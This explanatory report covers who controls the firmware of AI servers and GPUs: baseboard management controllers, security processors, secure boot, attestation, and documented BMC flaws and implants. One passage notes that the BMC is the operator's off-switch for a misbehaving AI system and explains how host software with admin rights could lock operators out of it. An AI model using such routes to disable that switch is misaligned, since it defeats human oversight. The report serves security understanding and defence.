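# Who can reach and control the firmware of AI chips and servers

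## The hidden computers in an AI server and the parties behind them

An AI server is a computer built around several AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Each server also contains many smaller computers that most users never see. One lets staff manage the machine remotely, others start and check the main chips, and others are inside network cards, drives and power supplies. They all run firmware, which is software stored in a device to start and run its hardware, beneath any operating system. Depending on the part, whoever controls its firmware can read the server's state, change what the server runs or switch it off.

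NIST, the US standards institute, describes firmware as low-level control software stored in memory that survives a loss of power. The best-known of many examples is the BIOS, the program that prepares a computer's hardware and then hands control to the operating system. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft finalized in 2018, Regenscheid (2017) estimated that one system may contain "tens or hundreds" of small programmable controllers.

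Control of these servers matters because they hold the weights of trained AI models, which are files of numbers that take enormous amounts of computation to produce and almost none to copy. A handful of companies design most of the accelerators, and Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments could regulate AI through its hardware only while so few firms manufacture the chips. AI developers also rent much of their compute, so the company whose model runs on a server often has no access to the small computers inside it, while the company that owns the building does.

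### Inside one server

NVIDIA, the US company that designs the most widely used accelerators, makes the DGX H100 server, which has eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Most of the parts relevant here sit on two trays, a motherboard tray with the main processors and a GPU tray with the accelerators. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* treats the two trays separately.

The host is the part that resembles an ordinary computer. It has two 56-core Intel Xeon processors and 2 terabytes of memory, and it runs a version of the Ubuntu Linux operating system. Customers who rent the machine normally work on the host and see little else.

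Intel puts another computer, the Management Engine, next to its host processors. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, and it helps to start the platform. Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues (2022) report in *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security*, an Intel white paper, that most Intel platforms, including servers, contain the engine, but they give details only for PC chips. In those chips, it has a 32-bit processor derived from the Intel 486 and up to 1,920 kilobytes of memory isolated from the host. AMD, Intel's main rival, builds a similar part, the AMD Secure Processor, into its chips. According to AMD (2025), it protects cryptographic keys and checks firmware at start-up.

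The key part for controlling an AI server remotely is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that can monitor the server, update it, and turn it on and off. The BMC has its own network port and can run when nothing else in the server does. The DGX H100, for example, needs three of its six power supplies to start, and with fewer, only the BMC works. Engineers use the term out-of-band management for controlling a server through a channel that does not depend on its operating system.

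An administrator who logs in to the BMC can read sensors, list every GPU with its firmware version, use a remote console that works like the host's own screen and keyboard, turn off the power, force a hard reset, and update firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. The administrator can also download or erase some of the system's logs. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* adds that Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, lets the administrator change the BIOS settings, the order in which the host looks for an operating system, and even the master key behind its start-up checks. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used BMC firmware package, and their *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that an intruder in a BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

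The GPU tray carries the eight accelerators, four switch chips that connect them, and its own management controller. Each GPU also contains several small processors, whose firmware is signed by NVIDIA and mostly closed to outside inspection, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The server also has ten NVIDIA network cards, eight for traffic between servers and two for storage and ordinary management. These cards run firmware too, and they carry the intermediate results of a model spread across many servers.

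Much of this firmware is stored in flash chips on the boards, which keep their contents without power. Wiping the drives and reinstalling the operating system therefore doesn't change it. This persistence attracts attackers who want long-term access, and it also means a failed update can leave a machine unable to start.

Several companies have code in one such server. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, released in July 2026, has about two dozen firmware entries. They cover NVIDIA's own parts, data switches from Broadcom, signal boosters from Astera Labs, network controllers from Intel, drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, and power supplies from Delta and LiteOn. Some entries are alternatives, so no single machine contains them all. NVIDIA bundles the firmware into one archive on its customer support portal, and an operator installs it either through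 the BMC or from the host. Updating the motherboard tray one part at a time takes about 85 minutes, including nearly 25 for the BMC.

### What newer systems change

Remote management of eight-GPU servers has changed little. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, the manual for the later DGX B300, describes the same remote console, power controls and firmware updates.

The larger change came when NVIDIA began to sell whole racks as single machines. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two Grace processors, which NVIDIA designs, so Intel no longer supplies the host processor. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* also lists two network switches in each rack that serve only out-of-band management. Lenovo's tray for this system has one management port for the BMC and another for its BlueField card, a network card that contains a complete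 computer. NVIDIA's update instructions for these racks list separate firmware packages for the BMC, the GPU-side management controller, the BlueField card, the other network cards, the switch trays and the power shelves.

NVIDIA designed all six of the new chips it lists for the 2026 Vera Rubin generation, from host processor to network card, so fewer companies now design a server's main chips. The BlueField-4 in each tray controls all network traffic in and out, and NVIDIA intends cloud companies to set this chip's rules through a separate out-of-band port. This gives the operator a control point that the tenant's operating system cannot override.

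### How a device checks its firmware

Firmware controls what a device does, so its maker has good reason to stop strangers from replacing it. Nearly every method starts with a root of trust, the fixed hardware and keys that every later check of the device's firmware depends on. In its *roots of trust* entry, NIST describes these parts as "inherently trusted" and says they therefore "must be secure by design". For example, the first code that Intel's Management Engine runs is built into the silicon. Gehler and colleagues note that Intel cannot patch this code afterwards, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip.

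A maker marks firmware as genuine by signing it with a secret key, called the signing key. Intel signs each release with a private key that it keeps in a special vault device at a secured facility. The chip's permanent code contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. If the check passes, the firmware was signed with Intel's key and not a single character has changed since. The check does not show that the firmware is harmless, so anyone who holds the signing key, including a thief, can produce harmful firmware that the device will accept.

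Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. According to Dell, when one of its servers with AMD processors powers on, the main cores wait while the AMD Secure Processor runs its own firmware and authenticates the BIOS. The BIOS then checks the program that loads the operating system, and so on. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the same principle inside the GPU, which runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The keys in these chains can come from unexpected companies. NVIDIA's July 2026 update for the DGX H100 added a Microsoft key to the machine's start-up checks, under the authority of NVIDIA's own master key, although the server ships with Linux.

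Secure boot protects the device itself, but a remote customer cannot see whether it took place. With attestation, the device sends a signed report about its identity and the firmware it is running, and someone elsewhere checks it. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, gives the example of a bank whose system refuses to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. An AI developer could likewise withhold its model weights until a rented GPU has passed the check. The developer sends a random number, and the device signs it together with fingerprints of its firmware, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. A verifier then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

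For NVIDIA hardware, much of this depends on NVIDIA. The company burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture, runs a verification service and publishes the approved values. For the external chips that guard other parts' firmware, it supports only its own attestation certificates (NVIDIA, 2026). A tenant who relies on attestation therefore needs to trust the operator less but the chip designer more.

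In the switch trays of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the BMC collects the signed reports and passes them to the outside verifier, according to NVIDIA. A hijacked BMC could fail to deliver a report, but it could not forge one, because each component signs with a key that the BMC never receives.

### Reading, altering and denying

That difference between forging and withholding applies throughout this subject. Control over a server's hidden computers can give a party the power to read, alter or deny, and a party with one of these powers may lack the others.

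Reading means obtaining a tenant's data, model weights, or telemetry, which is data on a machine's condition and use. A BMC routinely reports temperatures and power draw, and Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, accelerator type and network use for billing. Weights are far more valuable than telemetry, and nobody can recall a copy once it has left the server. They also take up little space for their value. The eight GPUs of a DGX H100 have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, so one of the server's 3.84-terabyte drives could hold six copies of any model that fits in that memory. Even the BMC's network port could carry 640 gigabytes in about an hour and a half at full speed. These calculations concern only size, since none of the BMC functions in NVIDIA's manual reads GPU memory.

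Altering means changing firmware, settings or the computation itself. It is the broadest power because it often makes the others possible. Someone who can replace a device's firmware may be able to make it copy data out or prevent it from starting. Regenscheid warned of both, and added that the original manufacturer might have to reprogram a badly damaged machine.

Denying means stopping the server's work by cutting the power, locking out the administrators or refusing updates. Cutting the power takes effect at once and everyone notices, while refusing updates works slowly, because the machine keeps running with flaws that other owners have repaired. Denying is the easiest to do, since someone with only a BMC password can switch off a server but could not read its data.

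Technical defences are weakest against the power to interrupt service. Confidential computing uses hardware isolation and encryption meant to keep a machine's operator from reading or altering what runs on it. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's version, which aims to protect data and computation even from an adversary who controls the host's operating system and boot firmware, reaches the GPU through the BMC, or removes the GPU from the machine. It does not aim to protect availability, and an adversary who controls the host can interrupt service "at will".

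### The parties and their channels

Some of the companies behind a DGX H100 are easy to miss, and the server's buyer may never have signed a contract with them. The hardware list in Ubuntu's *NVIDIA DGX-H100* includes a graphics device from ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm. ASPEED builds such graphics circuits into its BMC chips, so it almost certainly made the BMC. American Megatrends (AMI), a US company whose code runs in many brands of server, supplied the firmware package in which NVIDIA's researchers found their 18 vulnerabilities.

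In the table, "could" refers to technical capacity. It does not imply that a party has used the power or would want to.

| Party | Example | Main channel | Powers the channel could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | NVIDIA, Intel, AMD | Signing keys and firmware updates for its chips | Alter, and through altered firmware read or deny; deny by refusing updates |
| BMC chip maker | ASPEED | Design of the chip and its permanent start-up code | Alter before delivery, and through that read or deny; little reach after sale |
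| Firmware supplier | AMI | Code for the BMC or BIOS, usually delivered by the server builder | Alter, and through that read or deny; deny by withholding repairs |
| Server builder | NVIDIA for the DGX; Dell, Lenovo | Assembly, update packages and support contracts | Alter; deny by refusing updates; read telemetry that customers send |
| Operator and its contractors | A cloud company and its repair technicians | BMC accounts, the management network and physical access | Read, alter and deny; confidential computing limits the first two |
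| Tenant | An AI developer | The operating system or virtual machine it rents | All three over its own work; over others only through a flaw or poor separation |
| Attacker | A criminal group or an intelligence service | Stolen passwords or keys, unrepaired flaws, tampering during delivery | Whatever the captured channel gives |
| State with jurisdiction | The United States over NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, AMI and Dell; Taiwan over ASPEED; the country where the data centre stands over the operator | Legal orders to a company | Those the company holds, as far as law and technology allow |

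Attackers and states mostly need other parties to gain access to a server's firmware. An attacker has to capture a channel that belongs to someone else, and a state has to find a company it can compel, so the server's security depends partly on where its suppliers are based. Several states can have leverage over the same server. For example, at least four legal systems apply to a US-designed server in a Gulf data centre with a Taiwanese management chip and a European tenant.

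The tenant's row depends on what the tenant rents. A customer with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others, normally has little access to the firmware. A customer who rents the whole server with administrator rights has much more, because NVIDIA documents commands that change the BMC's network settings from the host's operating system. Unless the operator blocks that path, one tenant could leave changes in place that affect the next.

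Vendors and operators differ most in how directly they can act. An operator can turn a server off immediately. A vendor can use its signing key to approve firmware for every machine of a model worldwide, but on a DGX H100 a new firmware package stays on NVIDIA's support portal until the operator downloads and installs it. New firmware for the external chips that protect the BMC's and the BIOS's firmware takes effect only after someone also cuts mains power to the whole machine, by pulling the plugs or using a switchable power strip.

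## Remote management controllers and their flaws

Cutting mains power is the only sure way to stop a baseboard management controller (BMC). The chip runs on a standby circuit, separate from the one that feeds the host, and starts as soon as the server has mains power. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes it as "an always-on server attached to your server". The BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts, and it accepts connections before the host has run any firmware.

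### From the BMC to the host

Administrators reach the BMC over a network. Most network plans are based on a layout in which the BMC has its own port and cable, connected to a management network that carries no other traffic. The same chips also support a cheaper layout, in which the BMC shares the host's network port and the host's network card forwards traffic addressed to the BMC. In that layout, the access rules an operator wrote for the server's ordinary traffic also determine who can reach the BMC. A single command can switch a BMC between the two layouts, and some operators discover only by accident that theirs is reachable from the public internet.

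Most commands travel through one of two interfaces, IPMI or its successor, Redfish. IPMI's login procedure dates from 2004. Nearly all large server makers support Redfish. Many servers offer both, so an administrator who uses only Redfish may have left IPMI switched on.

An administrator logged in to the BMC can do most of what someone standing at the machine could. For the remote console, the BMC captures the host's screen and sends keystrokes to the host over an internal USB connection. It can also present a file on the administrator's laptop as a USB drive, and the host can start from that drive instead of its own disk. The BMC is also wired to the host's power and reset circuits. On some boards it can write directly to the flash chip that contains the BIOS, which helps when the host can't start after a failed update.

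These ordinary product features explain why control of a BMC usually gives control of the host. NVIDIA's security researchers used a BMC's remote screen to change the host's start-up settings and get a command line on its operating system without any of its passwords. Secure Boot, the usual form of secure boot on PCs and servers, was off on that machine, but it would have done little to stop them. They also used the BMC to write to the host's flash chip, and NVIDIA confirmed by testing that this could disable Secure Boot.

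The host's disk was unencrypted in that test. An AI developer's files on the drives are therefore the first thing at risk. An intruder who restarts the host will usually lose the model weights in its memory, but can copy unencrypted weights from a drive or wait until the developer loads them again.

Some BMCs can read the host's memory without a restart. In 2019, researchers used the BMC of an HPE server to extract encryption keys from a host that the NotPetya malware had locked. The BMC could read and write a 16-megabyte window of the host's memory, with no software on the host and no login. Another researcher showed that year that Dell's BMC had the same access. Moore found memory access harder on newer boards, where the host's own memory protection can block it, and ranks it as the most difficult step in an attack chain. Attackers can still use the easier routes through the keyboard, the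 start-up drive and the BIOS.

### Why the host can neither see nor refuse it

A server's security software runs on the host's processor and monitors the host's operating system. The BMC's programs run on a separate chip, in memory that the host's tools do not inspect. *BMC&C*, a report by the firmware security company Eclypsium, says that security software cannot distinguish an intruder's keystrokes through the BMC's keyboard from an administrator's. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the intruder, because the BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are not stored on the host's disk.

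The same independence is useful to the operator. The BMC can cut the host's power directly, without waiting for the operating system to shut down. Malware, a frozen program or an AI system that the operator wants to stop cannot block the power cut once the BMC acts on the operator's command.

This works only while the operator still controls the BMC. Moore documents that on many servers, software with administrator rights on the host can add BMC accounts, change BMC passwords or replace the BMC's firmware. A hostile program with those rights could lock the operator out in advance, and someone would have to cut the mains power to turn the server off. An operator who wants a dependable off switch therefore has to protect the BMC from the host as well as the network.

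An attacker who takes over a BMC gets the same switch. Eclypsium describes a simple form of extortion in which the BMC shuts the host down every few seconds and locks out the administrators, who would normally use the BMC to recover a broken server. Staff could easily mistake this for a hardware fault. In a laboratory, other researchers destroyed two Intel Xeon processors by using malicious BMC firmware to raise the voltage far above the chips' rating.

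### One supplier's firmware in many servers

AMI's BMC firmware, MegaRAC, runs on millions of devices. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies that have used it.

NVIDIA's security team studied MegaRAC because NVIDIA's own hardware contained it. The team presented the work as *Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023) at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. It had no source code, so it worked backwards from the firmware image. It wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to gain access) for nine of the attacks it found possible.

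The 18 vulnerabilities included tiny differences in response time that revealed whether a username existed. The user database encrypted its passwords but stored the keys beside them. An undocumented interface let someone with a BMC login read and write the memory of a running program. The worst flaw was in the login code, where overlong input could overwrite neighbouring memory and let an outsider run code without logging in.

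Programmers have known about this last kind of error for decades, and modern systems have defences that make it hard to exploit. They refuse to run code from areas meant for data, load programs at unpredictable addresses, and place check values in memory to detect overwriting. MegaRAC had none of these defences, nor did it confine its programs to limit the damage from a break-in. The exploit was therefore easy to write. Tereshkin and Zabrocki could combine about a dozen flaws to go from no knowledge of a remote BMC to a lasting implant in the server's flash memory.

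NVIDIA gave AMI detailed reports and published its own customer notices while AMI's went through the usual process. The work took place in a laboratory, but the flaws were in firmware that companies had already installed widely.

Eclypsium had another reason to examine MegaRAC. In August 2022 it learned that AMI source code was online after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, one of AMI's business partners. Eclypsium studied the code in case criminals were doing the same, and disclosed five flaws between December 2022 and January 2023.

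In July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed two more flaws in MegaRAC. The software could be set to accept requests from its own host without a password, and an outsider could disguise a request as coming from the host. The other flaw was a developer tool, left on by default, that ran any code sent to it and gave that code full rights on the BMC. Together the flaws scored 10, the maximum on the standard severity scale. Eclypsium had developed its attack within hours and had seen no sign that anyone was using it in the field.

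AMI fixed the disguise flaw, but a very similar one, which also scored 10.0, turned up in later versions. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* made it public in March 2025 as CVE-2024-54085, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Eclypsium's researchers created an administrator account without entering a password on an HPE server with the latest firmware. They could not determine whether AMI's fix had been incomplete or another change had introduced the new flaw.

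On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until 16 July to act. CISA did not name the attackers or victims, or describe what the attackers did with their access. The listing is good evidence of real attacks, but not of the worst outcome Eclypsium fears, in which thousands of servers restart endlessly and nobody can stop them.

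The date also shows how slowly fixes reach servers. AMI sells its firmware to server makers, so most operators cannot install AMI's patch directly. Each maker must merge the patch into its own version of the firmware and release an update for each affected model. The operator must then take the server out of service to install the update. HPE and Lenovo published notices promptly in March. When CISA confirmed the attacks more than three months later, Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reported that many companies were still waiting for complete patches. Buying a new server doesn't avoid the problem because, according to Eclypsium, new equipment nearly always arrives with old firmware.

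### Implants and failed firmware checks

An owner can patch a flaw or change a stolen password, but neither step removes firmware that an intruder has already altered. A real-world example is iLOBleed, malware that the security company Amnpardaz found in the BMCs of HPE servers in 2021. It had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. The administrator was unlikely to notice, because a BMC reports its own firmware version.

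In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated Cloudborne, an attack on rented bare-metal servers, where the customer gets a whole machine instead of a virtual one. A customer could install malicious BMC firmware and return the server, and the firmware would still be there when the next customer rented the machine. Eclypsium reported no criminal use of the attack. AI developers often rent whole GPU servers this way for weeks or months and then return them.

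Signature checks should prevent both kinds of implant, but the check on Supermicro servers, which are common in GPU data centres, failed repeatedly. The BMC verified Supermicro's signature, but it used a list inside the firmware file to determine which parts of that file to verify. An attacker could change the list so that the BMC checked genuine code it would never run, then installed malicious code alongside it. The attacker needed administrator access to the BMC but not a signing key.

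NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. In September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that researchers at the security company Binarly could get around the fix. They also found a related flaw on another Supermicro board, whose root of trust should have caught altered firmware at start-up. The root of trust checked only the first program in the start-up sequence, so their modified operating system ran anyway.

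Supermicro's second repair also failed. In January 2026, *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reported that the third repair had worked, after more than a year. Supermicro had still not replaced its signing keys.

Binarly carried out these attacks on its own test boards. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), MITRE's official record for the flaw on the board with a root of trust, includes a CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation. The flaw is still serious when combined with others, because it lets an attacker turn brief access to a BMC into permanent control.

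### New flaws and exposure in 2026

The discoveries so far each concern one or two suppliers. In 2026 Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. Language models did much of the analysis, processing 38 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a month. He confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical.

Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login. Four chains of flaws, in the firmware of three vendors, are more worrying because they give an outsider administrator rights without one. Some arise because the BMC accepts login messages in the wrong order, and others because the sender of a message can decide whether the BMC checks that it is authentic. TechSpot reports that the message-order problem affects HPE, Supermicro, the open-source firmware OpenBMC, and systems that NVIDIA and the Chinese maker H3C derived from OpenBMC. Moore's team tested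 its findings on nine physical servers. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* withholds the technical details of individual flaws until vendors have had time to respond.

In April, Network World (2026) reported that Cisco had patched a critical flaw in how its BMC handles password changes. The flaw could let an outsider gain administrator access over the network.

An older weakness is in IPMI's login procedure. The BMC sends the caller a code calculated from the account's password before the caller has proved that they know it. The caller can then abandon the login and test guesses on other hardware, where the BMC's limits on failed logins don't apply, until one produces the same code. The CVE catalogue has listed this flaw since 2013 as CVE-2013-4786, and vendors cannot fix it without departing from the IPMI standard. The standard also requires the BMC to store passwords in a form that it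 can recover, so an intruder who reads its storage can often recover them too.

GPUs have made it much faster to guess a BMC's password from its hash. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes research by the security company Lava into Supermicro's factory passwords, which consist of ten capital letters. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, passwords. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, so an attacker could use one AI server to break into others. Lava tested two BMCs at a US company that rents out GPU servers and permits such tests, and recovered both passwords. Lava went no further and reported the problem, and the company closed the exposure the same day or soon after.

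Several groups have counted the BMCs that anyone on the internet can reach.

| Published | Source | Devices in the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Eclypsium | AMI MegaRAC controllers on the internet | About 1,000 |
| July 2025 | Censys | Devices on the internet that appeared to run MegaRAC | 4,110 |
| July 2026 | Lava, in Help Net Security | BMCs on the internet that responded to IPMI | 36,872, of which 24,650 sent a password code |
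| August 2026 | Moore | BMCs of all makes on the internet | 83,659; 24,129 devices in the same scan sent a password code |
| August 2026 | Moore | BMCs in a sample of company networks | 130,430; 61,817 devices in the sample sent a password code |

The rows do not form a trend, because the searches covered different products and used different methods. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025), for instance, inferred the firmware from security certificates and could not determine which devices had the patch. Decoys set by security researchers also complicate the counts. Moore classified more than a fifth of the hosts that responded to his internet scan as decoys and left them out of the BMC total.

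Moore cites a 2013 census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40 per cent of them vulnerable. The number has since fallen, but by less than one would expect for a problem with a known remedy.

Someone had already gained enough access to at least one exposed BMC, an HPE controller, to change its login page. Lava found a ransom note there demanding 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker encrypted any data.

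### The isolated-network defence

Vendors and operators usually respond to most of these flaws by saying that a BMC belongs on an isolated network. Supermicro said so when Lava reported the weak passwords, and also advised changing them. NVIDIA recommends isolation too. In June 2023 the US government gave federal agencies 14 days to remove exposed management interfaces from the internet. Isolation does give some protection, because an outsider cannot request a password code from a BMC that no outside connection can reach.

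Inside company networks, however, about 47 per cent of the devices in Moore's sample sent a password code, against 19 per cent of those on the public internet. Administrators seem to take less care with a BMC that they believe is out of reach. Taking the BMC off the internet lowers Eclypsium's severity score for CVE-2024-54085 only from 10.0 to 9.6 on one version of the scale. An attacker who has broken into any machine on the management network can still use the flaw.

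The stronger objection to relying on isolation is that every BMC is also connected to its own host. Waisman and Soler (2018) found in *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* that on most servers an attacker with administrator rights on the host could take over even a fully patched BMC without a password.

The reason, according to Moore, is that IPMI includes a channel inside the server through which the host sends commands to the BMC, and in common firmware the BMC treats everything on it as coming from an administrator. HPE has a similar channel with an automatic login. Two older generations of ASPEED's BMC chips shipped with even broader access, which let the host read and write all of the BMC's memory. Researchers made this public in January 2019. Firmware can turn this access off, but vulnerable products remained on sale for years afterwards.

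Eclypsium pointed out that an attacker who had taken over the host could also exploit AMI's 2023 flaws, even if nothing was plugged into the BMC's network port. If the BMC is on a management network, the attacker can then use that network to reach many other BMCs, which are often the same model with the same flaws. Traffic between BMCs attracts little attention.

A third way in is through the server's other components. The BMC regularly queries the network cards, power supplies and GPU boards over an internal connection, and Moore found that it trusts whatever is attached there. A counterfeit card, or a genuine one with compromised firmware, could send the BMC malicious replies, and rules on the management network would not block them.

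The host-side route matters most on bare-metal servers. A tenant with a virtual machine would first have to break out of it, but a bare-metal tenant can reach the BMC without exploiting another flaw unless the operator has closed the internal channels. Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable the IPMI channel for this reason. The risk has also led some AI cloud companies to look for flaws themselves. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the in-house attack team at CoreWeave, one of these companies, with finding a high-severity flaw that let a BMC administrator run arbitrary commands on the controller.

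Even with closed channels and a separate network, the operator's own management software remains a possible route to the BMCs, because it needs access to both them and the tenants. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (July 2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program cloud companies use to prepare bare-metal servers for customers. A user with permission to set up a server could send commands of their choice to its BMC. A separate management network would not have prevented this, because Ironic sent the commands from inside that network.

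## The security processors inside an AI chip

Some of the controllers inside an NVIDIA GPU can read the GPU's memory, though NVIDIA documents no way for a BMC to do so. DEF CON's *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), the summary of a talk by NVIDIA staff, reports 10 to 40 controllers per chipset. They are small processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design, and NVIDIA's total shipments of them passed one billion in 2024.

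Three of these controllers largely determine who controls an H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that comes after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU while it works. SEC2, also called the Secure Processor, protects data and commands when the GPU runs in confidential-computing mode.

### Studying closed firmware from outside

NVIDIA has published little about these parts. A developer who asked on the company's forum in 2023 how SEC2 works was told that SEC2 was an internal name and "Unfortunately, we do not document these further" (*About CE and SEC2*).

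The most detailed outside account is a study of the H100 that Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. They could not read the firmware, so they watched what went in and out of it. NVIDIA publishes the source code of two drivers, the programs the host uses to operate the GPU. The researchers added code to both drivers to record their exchanges with the GPU's controllers. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, is mostly closed-source, so they replaced a library it uses for encryption with a version that logged every call. NVIDIA's development kit helped them decode 1,588 types of management command.

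They then compared these records with NVIDIA's patents, a white paper, a conference talk and forum posts. The patents were the most detailed of these sources but also the hardest to interpret, because companies write patents broadly to cover designs they might never build.

This method reveals only the messages that cross the GPU's boundary, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what happens inside. For example, NVIDIA said in a 2023 talk that the FSP sets up confidential-computing mode and produces attestation reports, but the patents describe SEC2 doing both jobs. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct. They argue that the answer doesn't affect security, because both processors are in the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway. They also could not see how one processor starts another inside the chip, or how the closed parts of CUDA protect a customer's data. They would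 have missed any firmware function that never communicated with the driver.

### What each processor does and can see

The FSP is the GPU's internal root of trust. It runs independently of the host and starts as soon as the GPU has power, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. An NVIDIA engineer wrote this text for a new open-source driver, and Courbot (2026), who maintains the driver's code, accepted it in June 2026. The FSP exchanges messages with the driver, checks firmware and gives access to the GPU's stored settings. None of these documented tasks involves the customer's model.

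The GSP has much wider access. It prepares the GPU for use, manages its resources and carries out the driver's management commands. In confidential-computing mode, the host cannot read the protected part of the GPU's memory. If the driver needs data from there, it requests it from the GSP, which encrypts the data and copies it to memory the driver can reach. The GSP must therefore be able to read the data before encrypting it. Model weights are in the same protected memory and must be unencrypted there for the GPU to compute with them.

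Firmware could also measure how the chip is used. Ansari reports that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other GPUs, and that firmware interfaces give access to them. NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and their existence doesn't mean anyone outside the data centre receives the readings.

SEC2 accepts work from both NVIDIA's main driver and the CUDA software that a customer's program uses, while the GSP communicates only with the driver. SEC2 checks signatures on commands, decrypts incoming data and erases memory that a program has finished with. It can also trigger a reset that deletes the encryption keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the rest of the server can access it. According to the patents, only SEC2 can read the unique identity key inside the chip, on which the GPU's attestation report depends. SEC2 can decrypt data but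 not encrypt it, and Gu and colleagues found no explanation for this.

Firmware on these processors runs at different privilege levels. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three levels for the controllers in NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which preceded the H100. Most of the description should also hold for later chips, according to the document. Code at the highest level "has access to pretty much everything on the chip". The host's processor can load such code into a controller, but the hardware checks the code's signature before running it. On Ampere, the GSP's main program ran at a lower level.

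### The start-up sequence

On boards with an external root of trust, the H100's start-up sequence begins outside the GPU, in a small separate chip, the CEC1736 from the US company Microchip. An NVIDIA engineer explained in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's forum about how SEC2 relates to the root of trust that this chip controls the board's flash memory, including updates to it. The chip checks the FSP's firmware and loads it. The FSP's permanent code then checks the firmware again.

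By the time the host loads the GPU driver, the FSP has finished starting and is waiting for a message. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware, which NVIDIA normally ships with each driver release. It consists of a small loader and a much larger program called the resource manager. The driver copies both into ordinary host memory, then sends the FSP a message containing the loader's location, a fingerprint of the loader, NVIDIA's signature and the public key for checking that signature.

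The FSP checks the signature and starts the loader. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks that it is genuine and unaltered, and starts it on the GSP. In confidential-computing mode, the GSP and the driver also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for all later encrypted traffic. According to the forum thread, SEC2 comes after the GSP in the sequence.

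| Code | Where it is before start-up | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| First code of the external root of trust | Permanent memory in the Microchip chip | Nothing; every later check depends on it |
| First code of the FSP | Permanent memory in the GPU | Nothing, for the same reason |
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | The external root of trust, then the FSP's permanent code |
| GSP loader | NVIDIA's driver package on the host | The FSP |
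| GSP resource manager | NVIDIA's driver package on the host | The GSP loader |
| SEC2 firmware | Not established by Gu and colleagues | Not established by Gu and colleagues |

Whoever installs the driver chooses the version of the GSP's firmware. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the driver ran inside a virtual machine that had a whole GPU to itself. A tenant with this arrangement can choose the version, but only from those NVIDIA has signed.

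Where the firmware is stored also affects how long a malicious change would last. The GSP loads a fresh copy from the driver package at each start, so an intruder would have to alter that package, and the signature check would then fail. The FSP's firmware stays in flash, which makes it a better place for a lasting implant. This is presumably one reason two separate chips check it.

### Settings that take effect after a reset

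Some of the GPU's behaviour depends on stored settings, which the Linux kernel documentation calls "knobs", instead of firmware. They include settings for confidential-computing mode, error correction for the GPU's memory, and the links between GPUs. Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next start, and a persistent value, which is stored in a small memory called the InfoROM and applies from then on.

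An administrator who turns on confidential-computing mode has to reset the GPU before the change takes effect. Until then, the stored setting differs from the mode the chip is running in, so an operator who checks only the stored setting could believe that the GPU is protected when it is not.

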